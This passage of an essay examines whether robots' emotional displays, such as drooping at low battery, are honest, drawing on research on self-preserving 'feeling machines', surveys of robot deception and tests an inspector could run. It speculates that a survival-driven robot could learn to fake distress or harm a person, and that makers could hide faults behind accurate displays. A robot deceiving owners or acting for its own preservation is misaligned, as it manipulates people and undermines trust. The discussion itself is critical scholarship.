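### Machines with something to lose

Damasio himself has suggested a different way to connect a low battery to feeling bad. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose that an intelligent machine should have an overriding goal of its own, which is to preserve itself as living things do. Machines that regulated their own condition in this way might have a reason to care about what they do, and something like feelings to judge it by.

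Man and Damasio want to build these machines with soft materials. A soft body can tear, and engineers have made soft electronic skins that detect and locate damage, as well as materials that heal themselves. According to a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), Man and Damasio believe that today's robots lack feelings because nobody designed them to represent their internal state in a way they could experience. They are proposing a new class of machines, not reporting on one they have built, and promise only "equivalents to feeling".

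Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues have since defined what it would mean for a machine to have something to lose. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), they call an agent mortal if it can enter a state it cannot recover from by its own actions. Its health is the likelihood that it will avoid such states over some period. It is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its body, senses or decision-making can reduce its future options.

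They measure those options with a quantity called empowerment, which expresses how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to a different outcome, it is

empowerment = log₂(number of outcomes the agent can reach)

A robot with enough charge to reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. With a flat battery it has 0, because every action leaves it where it is.

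A display tied to such a measure could be more useful than one tied to charge alone. A robot with 20 percent charge beside its dock has lost few options, but one with the same charge at the far end of a hospital may have to leave for the dock at once, so the second could droop while the first stayed upright. Butler's frustration over its late refill worked in a similar way.

But giving a robot a real stake in its battery could make its droop a less honest signal, because a machine that wants to survive has a reason to exaggerate. If drooping brings a person with a charging cable, a robot that learns from what keeps it running could learn to droop at 60 percent charge, just as chicks have a reason to beg harder than their hunger justifies. People now only have to ask whether a robot's maker has faked the display, but with a robot like this they would also have to ask whether the robot had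 learned to fake it.

Lim and Yalçin are uneasy about survival instincts for a different reason. A robot driven to reduce its own pain might try to remove the cause, which could be a person. ScienceAlert reports Man and Damasio's reply that robots with better feelings would also have better empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent does better when the others it depends on are able to act, so helping them serves its own future. This argument holds only as long as the robot needs people. They also say that gaining options by restricting others is "frequently" a bad strategy, so it may sometimes work.

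### Objections from both sides

Some critics think that soft, breakable robots would still have too little at stake. According to *Glamour muscles* (2023), robots described as vulnerable mostly undergo the forces around them. An organism, by contrast, works against its own decay by growing and repairing the structures that keep it alive. Robots can regain a lost function by using their remaining parts in new ways, but they do not grow new structures as a developing animal does.

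A Roomba counters one kind of decay when it returns to its charger, but it can't replace its brushes or build its own battery. An animal uses food both as fuel and as material for its body, so charging is like eating only in that it supplies energy.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further, arguing that a robot's sensors and motors only turn the world into symbols and symbols into movement, and that attaching a body to the computation in between doesn't give it any more experience. The paper holds that organisms have values of their own because their metabolism can fail. If this is right, neither an artificial insula nor being raised by caregivers would make a low battery matter to a robot.

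The opposite objection is that a body isn't necessary. Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* contrasts researchers who believe consciousness needs one, including Damasio, with theorists who think sufficiently sophisticated information processing is enough. If those theorists are right, a robot could feel bad about its battery without soft skin or any risk of dying, and a machine without a battery could have feelings too.

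These researchers disagree about what feeling requires, and an experiment with a drooping robot won't settle that. Whether the robot's droop tracks its battery charge doesn't depend on which of them is right.

### Scheutz's affect dilemma

Scheutz asks whether anyone should build robots with "affect", his general term for emotions, moods and similar states. He argues that every option could do harm.

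The first option is to leave affect out. Scheutz imagines an elderly woman who shows pain while a robot helps her out of bed. The robot doesn't need empathy to lift her, but if it shows no reaction, she may take that as a sign that it doesn't care.

The second problem is faking affect. A clumsy imitation will upset people, and a good one may lead them to bond with a machine that feels nothing for them. Scheutz calls such bonds unidirectional and warns that a machine could exploit them without suffering emotionally itself. He reports that people can become attached even to a Roomba.

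The third option is to give robots real affect. If their emotions differ too much from ours, people and robots will misread each other. If their emotions are humanlike, the robots may suffer as people do. Scheutz compares building such a robot to having a child, which also brings into the world someone who can suffer.

He concludes that real affect is the lesser evil, for five reasons:

- Building affect into machines helps scientists test theories of human emotion.
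- Affect can help a machine make good enough decisions when it has no time to calculate the best one.
- Negative feelings might stop a machine from acting unethically.
- Complex machines may develop such states whether or not anyone intends it, much as computers can deadlock although nobody designed them to.
- Robots that can return people's feelings would spare people from one-sided bonds.

The fifth reason explicitly allows for possible suffering in robots in order to reduce suffering in people, but it is doubtful that people would suffer less. A robot that truly felt bad about its low battery might still feel nothing for the person who charged it, so the bond could be as one-sided as before. A company that sold a million such robots would also have created a million machines that could suffer.

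Grounded displays avoid part of the dilemma because a robot doesn't need feelings to report its condition accurately. Scheutz himself gives the example of two robots that follow walls. One has a dedicated software component for it, while in the other the behaviour emerges from moving forward and turning away from obstacles. An engineer can easily give the first robot a light that comes on when the component is active. Scheutz suggests that a machine with an explicit internal state for trouble could signal it to its operator in the same way.

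A battery light tracks a real state, requires no capacity to suffer and gives people little reason to become attached. A drooping head can signal a low battery just as accurately, also without any suffering, but it still invites a one-sided bond. The women who scolded Kismet felt guilty because of its sad face, and a sad face caused by a low battery could easily have the same effect. Accuracy might even strengthen the bond, since an owner who finds that the robot needed charging each time it drooped has more reason to believe that it also feels something.

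The light and the droop would not help the woman in Scheutz's example, because they show the robot's condition and she needs a response to her own. A robot that has to comfort people still faces the dilemma, even if its other displays track its battery accurately.

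## A robot that says it is in pain: does a real state make a display honest?

A robot that droops only when it needs charging may still give its owner a false belief about its feelings. Philosophers have argued for years about whether displays that suggest feelings are deceptive, with little evidence of what other people think. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 adults online about Danaher's three kinds of deception.

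### The sore robot

Each participant read one of three stories:

- A care robot tells Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago (external state deception).
- A robot housekeeper in a rented holiday home records video of a guest without the guest's knowledge (hidden state deception).
- A robot works in a home goods store and chats with the staff to build relationships. While helping a worker called Anita to carry a heavy couch, it says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow." Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take over (superficial state deception).

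The couch story states that the robot cannot have feelings. Participants rated how deceptive the robot's behaviour was, from 0 to 100, and how much they approved of it, from −100 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive at all and how they would justify it.

| Story | Deceptiveness | Approval | Called it deceptive | Gave a common justification | Said nothing justified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
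| Lie to Maria | 62.4 | 22.7 | 55% | 58% | 6% |
| Secret recording | 78.3 | −74.6 | 73% | 24% | 36% |
| Sore robot | 60.4 | −39.3 | 55% | 27% | 23% |

Participants found the lie to Maria and the complaint about soreness equally deceptive, but their average approval of the two differed by 62 points. Falsehood alone can't explain why they disliked the complaint. The lie spared Maria grief, while the complaint made a colleague carry a couch needlessly. Of the participants who gave a common justification for the complaint, nearly all said the robot was trying to bond with Anita. Rosero and colleagues wrote only one story for each kind of deception, so their results can't separate the effect of the kind of deception from the effect of who gained by it.

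Danaher thinks that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. Only 22 percent of people who read the couch story agreed that the robot wasn't being deceptive, but they had read in the story that the robot had no feelings. Danaher's argument starts from the difficulty of knowing whether a robot has feelings, so the survey doesn't refute him.

The story doesn't mention the robot's motors either. If its shoulder motor had been overheating, Anita would have been right to stop it, and the complaint would have been useful. It would still have been inaccurate, since a motor that cools down within an hour won't be sore tomorrow. Rosero and colleagues didn't test a version like this, so nobody knows how much a real fault would have raised approval.

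### Pepper in the retirement villages

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied people who met an emotional robot in person. Fourteen residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, each had eight short sessions with Pepper over four weeks. Pepper told them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. In its emotive version it spoke faster and higher, with its chin up, when it was supposed to be happy, and slower and lower, with its chin down, when it was supposed to be sad. The neutral version did neither.

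Ten residents had four sessions with each version, and the other four met only the neutral one. The researchers scripted the robot's emotions to suit the conversation, and an experimenter prompted it to continue at the right moments, so the sadness it displayed did not reflect any internal state.

The ten residents who met the emotive Pepper rated it no differently from the neutral one on any of 13 scales, including trust, enjoyment and perceived intelligence. They did see Pepper as more of a social being than the four who met only the neutral version did (p = 0.046). But with 13 independent scales, at least one difference would pass the usual significance threshold by chance about half the time (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). Two residents became highly attached to Pepper, and both had met the emotive version. That would also happen by chance about half the time, since ten of the fourteen residents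 had met it (10/14 × 9/13 ≈ 0.49).

At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked the residents whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three said yes, but found the deception acceptable because the robot would otherwise have been too machinelike. The others said no, mainly because they saw Pepper as a machine or a tool. One said, "I realize it is a machine, therefore I do not find it deceptive."

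The residents were more forgiving than Rosero's participants, perhaps because nobody lost anything as a result of Pepper's sadness. They were also healthy, and thirteen of the fourteen had a partner and did not feel lonely. The three who found Pepper deceptive all had medium or high attachment scores, so a lonelier group might have answered differently.

### If the display tracks a real state

Neither study tested a grounded display. Suppose the robot's battery really is low and the display depends on its charge. On the simplest view, the display is then honest, and anything else people read into it is their own mistake. Similarly, a chick's begging is an honest signal of hunger even if a birdwatcher thinks the chick is sad.

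Fischer's *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* gives some support to the view that a real state makes a display honest. She counts battery status among a robot's "real needs" and argues that an emotional signal can prompt people to act on such a need without interrupting what they are doing. She considers a robot that drives around looking happy or sad for no such reason misleading at best.

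The comparison with the chick is flawed because the chick signals to its parent, which responds by bringing food, while the birdwatcher is only an onlooker. A robot's droop is meant for its owner, who may well mistake it for heartbreak. A defender of the simple view can reply that the mistake does no harm, because an owner who fetches the charger out of pity has still done the right thing.

When the charger is in the next room, it matters little whether a drooping robot is miserable or only low on battery. It matters much more if the owner is halfway to the airport when a neighbour calls to say the robot is drooping. An owner who believes the robot is suffering may turn back and miss the flight, even if leaving it uncharged would only mean an afternoon without vacuuming. Van Maris and colleagues mention the risk that people will put a robot's well-being before their own or other people's.

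### If people also infer a feeling

For this reason, others hold that tracking a real state is not enough if the display leads people to believe in a feeling that may not exist. Fischer quotes Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argue that robots can't improve people's well-being if they make people happy only by deceiving them about what robots are. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) argues that robot deception should be judged by its effects on the recipient. That standard would count against a droop that accurately tracks a robot's state but misleads the owner about whether the robot has feelings.

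Fischer's best reply is that whether people are deceived is an empirical question. She cites research in which children behaved socially towards a robot although they knew it was a machine. People also cry at films without believing the character is in pain. Someone who calls a robot "sad" may only be describing how it looks, and someone who apologises to it may be responding to a sad face out of habit. The women who felt terrible after scolding Kismet may not have believed it was hurt.

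The objection therefore applies only to some people. A designer can't tell which ones from how kindly they treat the robot, because kindness is evidence that the display moves them but not of what they believe.

Under Danaher's ethical behaviourism, by contrast, behaviour determines whether the feeling is genuine. Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that behaviour can't do this by itself. He imagines someone, B, who is loving towards A in every way but won't marry. A decides that the love isn't genuine. B then treats C in exactly the same way, and C has no doubts. Since the behaviour is the same, A and C must disagree because they explain it differently.

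Musiał argues that we should compare the best explanations of two behaviours instead of the behaviours themselves, using any relevant evidence, including the designers' intentions. His example is weaker than it looks, because A may be wrong about B. He leaves open how to choose between rival explanations, but a robot's designers can often settle the choice by showing which variable triggers the display, and nobody can do this for B.

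Under Musiał's test, the battery robot's droop is a genuine sign of low energy but not of misery. A tired dog and a drained robot both droop because they are short of energy. A miserable dog droops because it feels miserable, whereas the robot droops because its software has compared its charge with a threshold.

Danaher could accept the part about energy. Musiał notes that Danaher counts observable inner activity, such as brain activity, as a kind of behaviour, and a battery reading could count in the same way. The two could still disagree about misery, though a droop and a few whimpers would be far too little behaviour to convince even Danaher that the robot is miserable.

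### If people know it is a machine

A maker might avoid the problem by telling people what the robot is, as required by the rule against deceptive designs in the 2010 British Principles of Robotics. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the government mainly wanted to calm public fears of robots. The academics who drafted the principles added the point about deception because nearly all of them thought the greatest moral hazard was people's eagerness to invest themselves in charismatic machines.

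Disclosure seems to have protected most of the residents who met Pepper, who said they did not feel deceived because they knew it was a machine. Fischer, following the philosopher Andreas Matthias, suggests that robots should always be able to explain their emotional signals to anyone who asks. An owner could then ask a drooping robot what was wrong and learn that its battery was at 12 percent.

A general disclosure that the robot is a machine can correct an owner's false belief that it has feelings, but not a false belief about its battery level. If the robot droops on a full charge, an owner who knows it has no feelings will still fetch the charger unnecessarily.

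It also has to reach the right person at the right time. Visitors and children rarely read manuals, and the buyer may have forgotten them. Rosero and colleagues cite test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7, which photographed people in their homes, including someone on the toilet. Some of the pictures ended up on social media. iRobot confirmed that the people photographed had agreed to the collection in their user agreements, but few would have expected this when they clicked "accept".

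Constant reminders have drawbacks too, because people draw conclusions from what a robot mentions. Fischer had people teach a robotic wheelchair the names of places in a flat. With some people, the robot confirmed what it had understood ("I understood fridge") before asking a question, and with the others it only asked the question. People who heard the confirmations, at most three each, taught it 6 places on average, compared with 10 for the others. Fischer thinks the confirmations made the robot's understanding seem doubtful. A robot that kept saying it had no feelings might likewise make people wonder why it needed to.

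Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, call the British principle a step in the right direction but ask for more detail on what counts as deception. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether the principle is correct about the nature of robots. A rule that asked makers to disclose what triggers each display would be more specific, and would help with displays of battery level as well as displays of feeling.

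### If people don't mean it either

Fischer mainly argues that requiring every display to match an inner state sets a stricter standard than people themselves meet. In *Emotion Expression in HRI*, she and three colleagues cite a study in which bowlers tended to smile when they turned to face their friends, not when they knocked down the pins. In another study they cite, people listening to a story made much the same faces as the teller, although listeners and teller were most aroused at different moments.

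Fischer and her colleagues tested this by having a robot deliver bad news. In an online survey, 372 people each chose a kind of chocolate, then watched a video in which a robot told them it was unavailable. In one version, the robot gave only the facts and asked them to choose again. In the other, it added phrases such as "Oh, I'm really sorry". Participants found the apologetic robot friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging. Danish speakers, unlike the others, also found it more formal. They probably did not take the words as a sign of real distress, since it is hard to see why that would make the robot seem formal.

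The timing of a display also mattered. The same team had two small robots greet 36 visitors one after the other, lengthening some vowels in the greetings as people do when greeting a friend. The longer greeting improved ratings of the second robot but made no difference to the first. Fischer and her colleagues suggest that visitors may have assumed the second robot had heard the first conversation, so a warmer greeting suited it.

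A shop assistant can say she is sorry about chocolate without feeling grief, and a robot probably can too. The best argument that such phrases are harmless is that everyone knows not to take them literally. But a convention can excuse a display only if the people who see it know the convention. People have no such shared understanding about a robot that whimpers when its owner puts on a coat, so the owner doesn't know how seriously to take it.

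Fischer would limit robots' emotional displays to those that help people and robots work together, either because they show a real need or because the situation calls for them. She allows that displays of positive emotion may also be worthwhile because they make people feel good.

### Four ways to show a low battery

These views give different results for displays that depend equally on the battery. Suppose four robots each react when their charge falls below 15 percent, and at no other time. One turns on a red light, another droops, another says "I'm hungry", and the last says "please don't leave me".

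| Display | Does tracking the charge make it honest? | Does it suggest a feeling? | Does knowing it's a machine help? | Is it a real need or a convention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | yes | hardly | nothing to correct | real need |
| Droop | yes | to some owners | yes | real need |
| "I'm hungry" | yes, if people take it to mean charge | to young children, perhaps | yes | real need |
| "Please don't leave me" | only if someone has learned the code | yes | only with the feeling | neither |

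At 15 percent battery, a robot that uses half a percentage point a minute has 30 minutes left, which justifies a statement such as "I'll stop working in half an hour unless someone charges me". The red light conveys less because a person has to know what it stands for. "I'm hungry" implies an appetite, but most adults would take it as a figure of speech and look for the charger, since a robot can't want food.

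A robot that says "Please don't leave me" when its battery is low adds fear and attachment to its real state, and asks for company when it needs charging. An owner who believes it will sit down beside the robot, which will shut down half an hour later. Even an owner who knows that the robot can't be lonely won't learn from the words that it needs charging. If the robot can't dock by itself, it does need somebody to stay for a moment, but it could ask for that by saying "Please plug me in before you go."

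The robot's plea is a problem for the view that a display is honest if it tracks an internal state. The plea tracks the battery level perfectly, so someone who had studied the robot for a month could use it as a gauge. But a new owner will take it as a sign of loneliness, so it isn't an honest signal. The view is plausible only if it also considers what people understand by the display, including the feelings they infer.

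### A scale of deception

In their 2026 workshop paper *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani grade robots by what each robot claims about itself instead of by what people believe. They use three properties, each presupposing the one before it: being humanlike, having agency (goals of one's own), and having a self with emotions and a lasting identity.

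| Level | What the robot claims | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no deception | none of the three | "Beep. Boop." |
| 1, transparent | humanlikeness, while making clear that it is a machine | "I'm just a machine" |
| 2, implicit | agency as well, without correcting the user | "I'll think about it" |
| 3, explicit | a self as well | "I love our chats" |

They think most robots should stay at Level 1. They would allow Level 3 only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide, and only with the user's prior consent. They doubt that Level 3 is legal under the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour.

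The red light is at Level 0 and the plea is at Level 3. "I'm hungry" is probably at Level 3 too, since Babel and colleagues put a vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" there. The droop is harder to place. Babel and colleagues say that a silent robot that expresses emotion through movement already claims to be humanlike, but a droop implies a self only if it expresses sadness and not just low energy.

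A claim's level on the scale doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A robot that says "I'm hungry" at 10 percent charge and one that says it at 90 percent are at the same level, although only the first needs charging. Plain reports are also hard to place on the scale. Babel and colleagues discuss a robot that said "my computer vision system counts" a certain number of jelly beans. They note that "my" could count as a claim to agency, which would put the sentence at Level 2, although the sentence seems meant to remind people that the robot is a machine. "My battery is at 12 percent" is hard to place for the same reason.

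According to Babel and colleagues, one corrective sentence can bring a robot back to Level 1. After "I'm hungry", the robot could say "I mean that my battery is low", which removes the suggestion of appetite and tells the owner what they need to know. After the plea, it could say "I'm a robot and can't really be lonely". This would also return it to Level 1, but the owner still wouldn't know about the battery. The scale therefore measures reasonably well how much a display suggests about feelings, but it doesn't measure whether the display is accurate.

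### Honest about the battery, silent about the faults

A robot can also mislead people through the states it doesn't show, even if every display it makes is accurate. A robot vacuum cleaner might droop whenever its charge is low but keep its head up when its brush jams, although its software has recorded the jam. Its maker has a reason to design it this way, because an owner who charges a drooping robot feels useful, while one who sees it report a third jam in a week may ask for a refund.

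When a robot honestly signals a low battery, its failure to signal other faults can become more misleading. Suppose a new owner thinks it equally likely that the robot droops at any trouble, only at low charge, or at random. In the first month, every droop coincides with a low battery and nothing else goes wrong. This practically rules out random drooping and leaves the other two possibilities equally likely. The owner's confidence that the robot would droop for a jammed brush has risen from one third to one half, even though the robot droops only at low charge.

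Hidden state deception happens when a robot has registered a state that matters to a person but shows something that leads them to think all is well. The office robot Petra came close, since its software chose happiness whenever happiness tied with anger. A missing display isn't always deceptive. CoBot didn't show its battery level away from the charger, but none of its lights suggested that the battery was fine. A robot also isn't hiding a fault it fails to notice, as when Scheutz's delivery robot loses its parcel.

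The four views on grounded displays barely address omissions, because each judges one display at a time. The vacuum cleaner's droop tracks its battery, and a note in the manual that it is a machine would be true. Social convention might also excuse its silence, since people often answer "fine, thanks" when they have a headache. But a person with a bad back would be expected to mention it before helping to carry someone downstairs, and a care robot should likewise disclose a slipping gripper.

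Rosero's participants disapproved most of concealment, and they also blamed people other than the robot for it. In the recording story, 111 of 161 named the owner or manager of the property as deceptive. In the couch story, only 21 of 166 named the programmer or maker, and about three quarters thought that no one other than the robot had deceived anyone. Yet somebody must have written or approved the line about being sore. If the public blames the robot, the maker has less reason to remove such lines. Under the British principles, which Winfield reproduces in *draft ethical principles of robotics*, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

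### What an inspector could check

An inspector can test most of this without taking a position on robot feelings. Draining the battery and watching the display is only a start. A plea designed to keep the owner at home may depend on both the charge and the owner's movements, so the inspector should vary the two separately. Suppose that the robot gets 20 trials in each condition and makes its plea this often:

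| | Charge at 80 percent | Charge at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Person stays | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Person leaves | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The robot pleads in 26 of 40 trials at low charge and 14 of 40 at high charge, a difference of 30 percentage points. It pleads in 34 of 40 trials when its owner leaves and 6 of 40 when its owner stays, a difference of 70 points. The maker could truthfully say that the plea responds to the battery, but the plea depends more on whether the owner leaves.

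False alarms take many trials to rule out. If a robot droops in 5 percent of moments when it is fully charged, an inspector who watches 60 such moments has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no droop (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The original battery robot drooped at that rate when fully charged, and about a third of its droops were false alarms. To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, the inspector would need to watch about 300 moments. Some of them should be in ordinary homes, because software might detect that it is in a laboratory.

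To look for hidden states, the inspector could jam a wheel, cover a camera or pull an object out of the gripper, and see whether the display changes. The inspector could also cause two problems at once. In CoBot's ranking, one state could keep another off the lights, and a maker could use the same kind of ranking to let a low battery hide a failing motor. If the display didn't change, the robot's internal log would show whether the software had missed the fault or had recorded it without displaying it. If the maker refuses to release the log, the inspector can't tell a poor sensor from a concealed fault.

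The inspector should also check the strength of each display. A robot that droops almost as far with four hours of charge left as with ten minutes left is exaggerating, like a chick that begged as hard after a meal as before one. To compare displays for different states, the inspector could have people watch them in pairs and choose the more urgent one, as people did with Bector's hesitant arms. The inspector could then check whether the resulting order matches the harm that ignoring each state would cause. If an overheating motor triggers a small amber light and an hour without company triggers a whimper, the maker has put getting the owner's attention ahead of the owner's safety.

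None of these tests can show what people take a display to mean, so the inspector has to ask people. The inspector should start with open questions to those who have just seen the display, such as "What is the matter with the robot?" and "What would you do now?", and only then ask whether the robot feels anything. Because people can call a robot sad without believing it, it might be better to ask whether it would matter to the robot if nobody charged it. Van Maris and colleagues defined emotional deception for the residents before asking whether Pepper had been deceptive, which may have suggested an answer. Rosero and colleagues asked about a robot in a story rather than one people had just seen.

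A comparison display makes the answers easier to interpret. If 30 of 100 people who see the droop say it would matter to the robot, and 5 of 100 say the same of a red light with the same meaning, the droop itself accounts for about 25 of those 30. The sample should include people like those who will live with the robot, since an average over healthy adults could hide a much higher figure among children or people with dementia.
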